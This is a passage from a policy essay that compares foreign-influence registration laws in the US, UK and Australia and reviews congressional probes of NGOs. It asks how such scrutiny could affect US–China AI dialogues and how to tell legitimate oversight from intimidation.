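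It is hard to predict how strictly the government will enforce the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). A congressional aide told The Daily Signal in 2018 that there was "limited case law and a need for clarity". In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but the Justice Department has also warned unregistered agents that they risk prison, as The Ritz Herald reported. In July 2026 six House Republicans wrote of "possible vulnerabilities in current foreign disclosure laws" and asked the department to look for AI-related violations (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026).

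Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. People must register if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics, and a governing party such as the Chinese Communist Party counts as part of a foreign power. An ordinary request doesn't count as a direction, because the foreign power must have some hold over the person, such as a contract or payment. A stricter tier covers many more activities, but only for listed states. At launch, the list included Russia and Iran but not China, although some members of Parliament wanted China on it. A British scientist who accepted an invitation from Tsinghua would therefore usually have had nothing to register under the initial rules.

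Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, in force since December 2018, is tougher on former politicians. For the rest of their lives, former cabinet ministers must register nearly everything they do on behalf of a foreign government or a related body. Such a rule would address part of the worry about well-connected figures like Kissinger, but it would not cover work for private companies. The Australian parliament's intelligence committee concluded in 2024 that the scheme needed substantial reform.

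All three laws would help most with a participant who secretly worked for Beijing. They would do much less about an American who owns shares in a chip company. Registering can also mislead the public if it makes an independent scholar look like China's representative.

### What Congress has investigated

In 2018 two House Republicans questioned NRDC, the environmental group that put seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986, about its work in China. Inside Climate News' *GOP Congressmen Launch ‘Foreign Agent’ Probe Over NRDC’s China Program* reported that on 5 June Rob Bishop, chairman of the House Natural Resources Committee, and Bruce Westerman, who led its oversight panel, gave the group about a week to produce records of any payments from Chinese officials. They also asked for proof that it had registered as a foreign agent or an explanation of why it didn't have to. ChinaFile's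 *Letter from U.S. Congress Questions U.S. NGO’s Ties to Chinese Government* (2018) reported that they wrote that the group "appears to practice self-censorship" about China.

NRDC replied that it worked "on behalf of every American". ThinkProgress, a left-wing outlet, reported in *House Republicans escalate crusade against environmental groups working in China* that NRDC also told the committee it didn't have to register because it didn't act at the behest of a foreign government. Bishop and Westerman then sent a similar letter to WRI, another environmental group.

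It is fair to ask whether an organization softens its criticism of Beijing to keep its access, and people who join AI dialogues face the same temptation. But an organization can keep quiet to protect its visas without acting on anyone's behalf, and FARA doesn't require anyone to criticize China. The choice of target also made the inquiry less convincing. Roll Call (2018) described it as the committee's latest probe of private groups that opposed the Republican agenda on the environment and public land. An environmental law professor wrote in The Conversation that he feared the start of an attack on free speech. He was defending his own field, but the committee could have answered him by putting the same questions to companies that did business in China and supported its policies.

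More recently, on 16 April 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the United States Heartland China Association for "verifiable assurances" that it wasn't an unregistered Chinese agent (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The association promotes exchanges between China and states in the middle of the US. Moolenaar suspected it of links to the United Front, the Communist Party's network for winning influence outside its own ranks. He also asked for records from 2021 to 2025, including communications with American officials, LatestLY reported.

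Those are reasonable questions about an organization that introduces state officials to Chinese partners. But in the same letter, Moolenaar told the association to cut its ties with United Front groups immediately and stop serving as a "pawn" of Beijing, according to Domino Theory. He had stated his conclusion before he received the records. An AI dialogue would be hard to continue under such a demand, because its purpose is to meet people close to the Chinese state.

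In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations should have registered under FARA, naming the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists the Centre's activities, including lobbying federal lawmakers and speaking at the Senate's AI forum. Cruz's complaint was about European influence, but he would presumably be more alarmed if a Chinese institute did the same things.

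The six House Republicans who wrote in July 2026 with concerns about China relied on reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and mostly described opposition to American data centers. They didn't mention track two, but they asked whether groups engaged in "public advocacy" on export controls should register. That is broad enough to worry an American who helped write the National Committee's advice on chips, even if no foreign principal asked her to. Trump seemed unconcerned about Chinese money behind the opposition to data centers, saying "No, I'm not worried about it," according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

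No congressional inquiry into a US–China AI dialogue has become public. If one comes, legislators can do more than send letters. Committee chairmen have already pressed the tax authorities to act against tax-exempt groups they link to Beijing, according to The Bureau. Most American think tanks and non-profits depend on tax-exempt status, so even an unfounded threat to it could scare their donors away.

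### Telling oversight from intimidation

Congress has a legitimate interest in private talks that may shape policy, and even hostile questions about them can be worth asking. A committee that wanted to learn about the AI dialogues could write to every American organizer it knew of, including those whose participants favor strict chip controls. It could ask who paid, who attended, which officials received the results and which options the group rejected. If an organizer refused to name its funders, a subpoena would be justified, because naming them would do little to make the talks less candid.

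A demand for notes of what each Chinese participant said would be much harder to justify. Those notes could put someone in danger, and participants who feared such a demand would stop keeping them. If a committee needed the notes because it had specific evidence that someone had passed on restricted technology, it could limit its request to that person and read the notes in private.

How legislators treat the more open organizers will influence the others. The National Committee published its delegates and recommendations, so a hostile chairman could investigate it more easily than the Geneva company talks. If publishing names mainly gets delegates accused of working for Beijing, other organizers will stop publishing them. When the Senate pursued Pugwash in 1960, the scientists responded by telling the public less.
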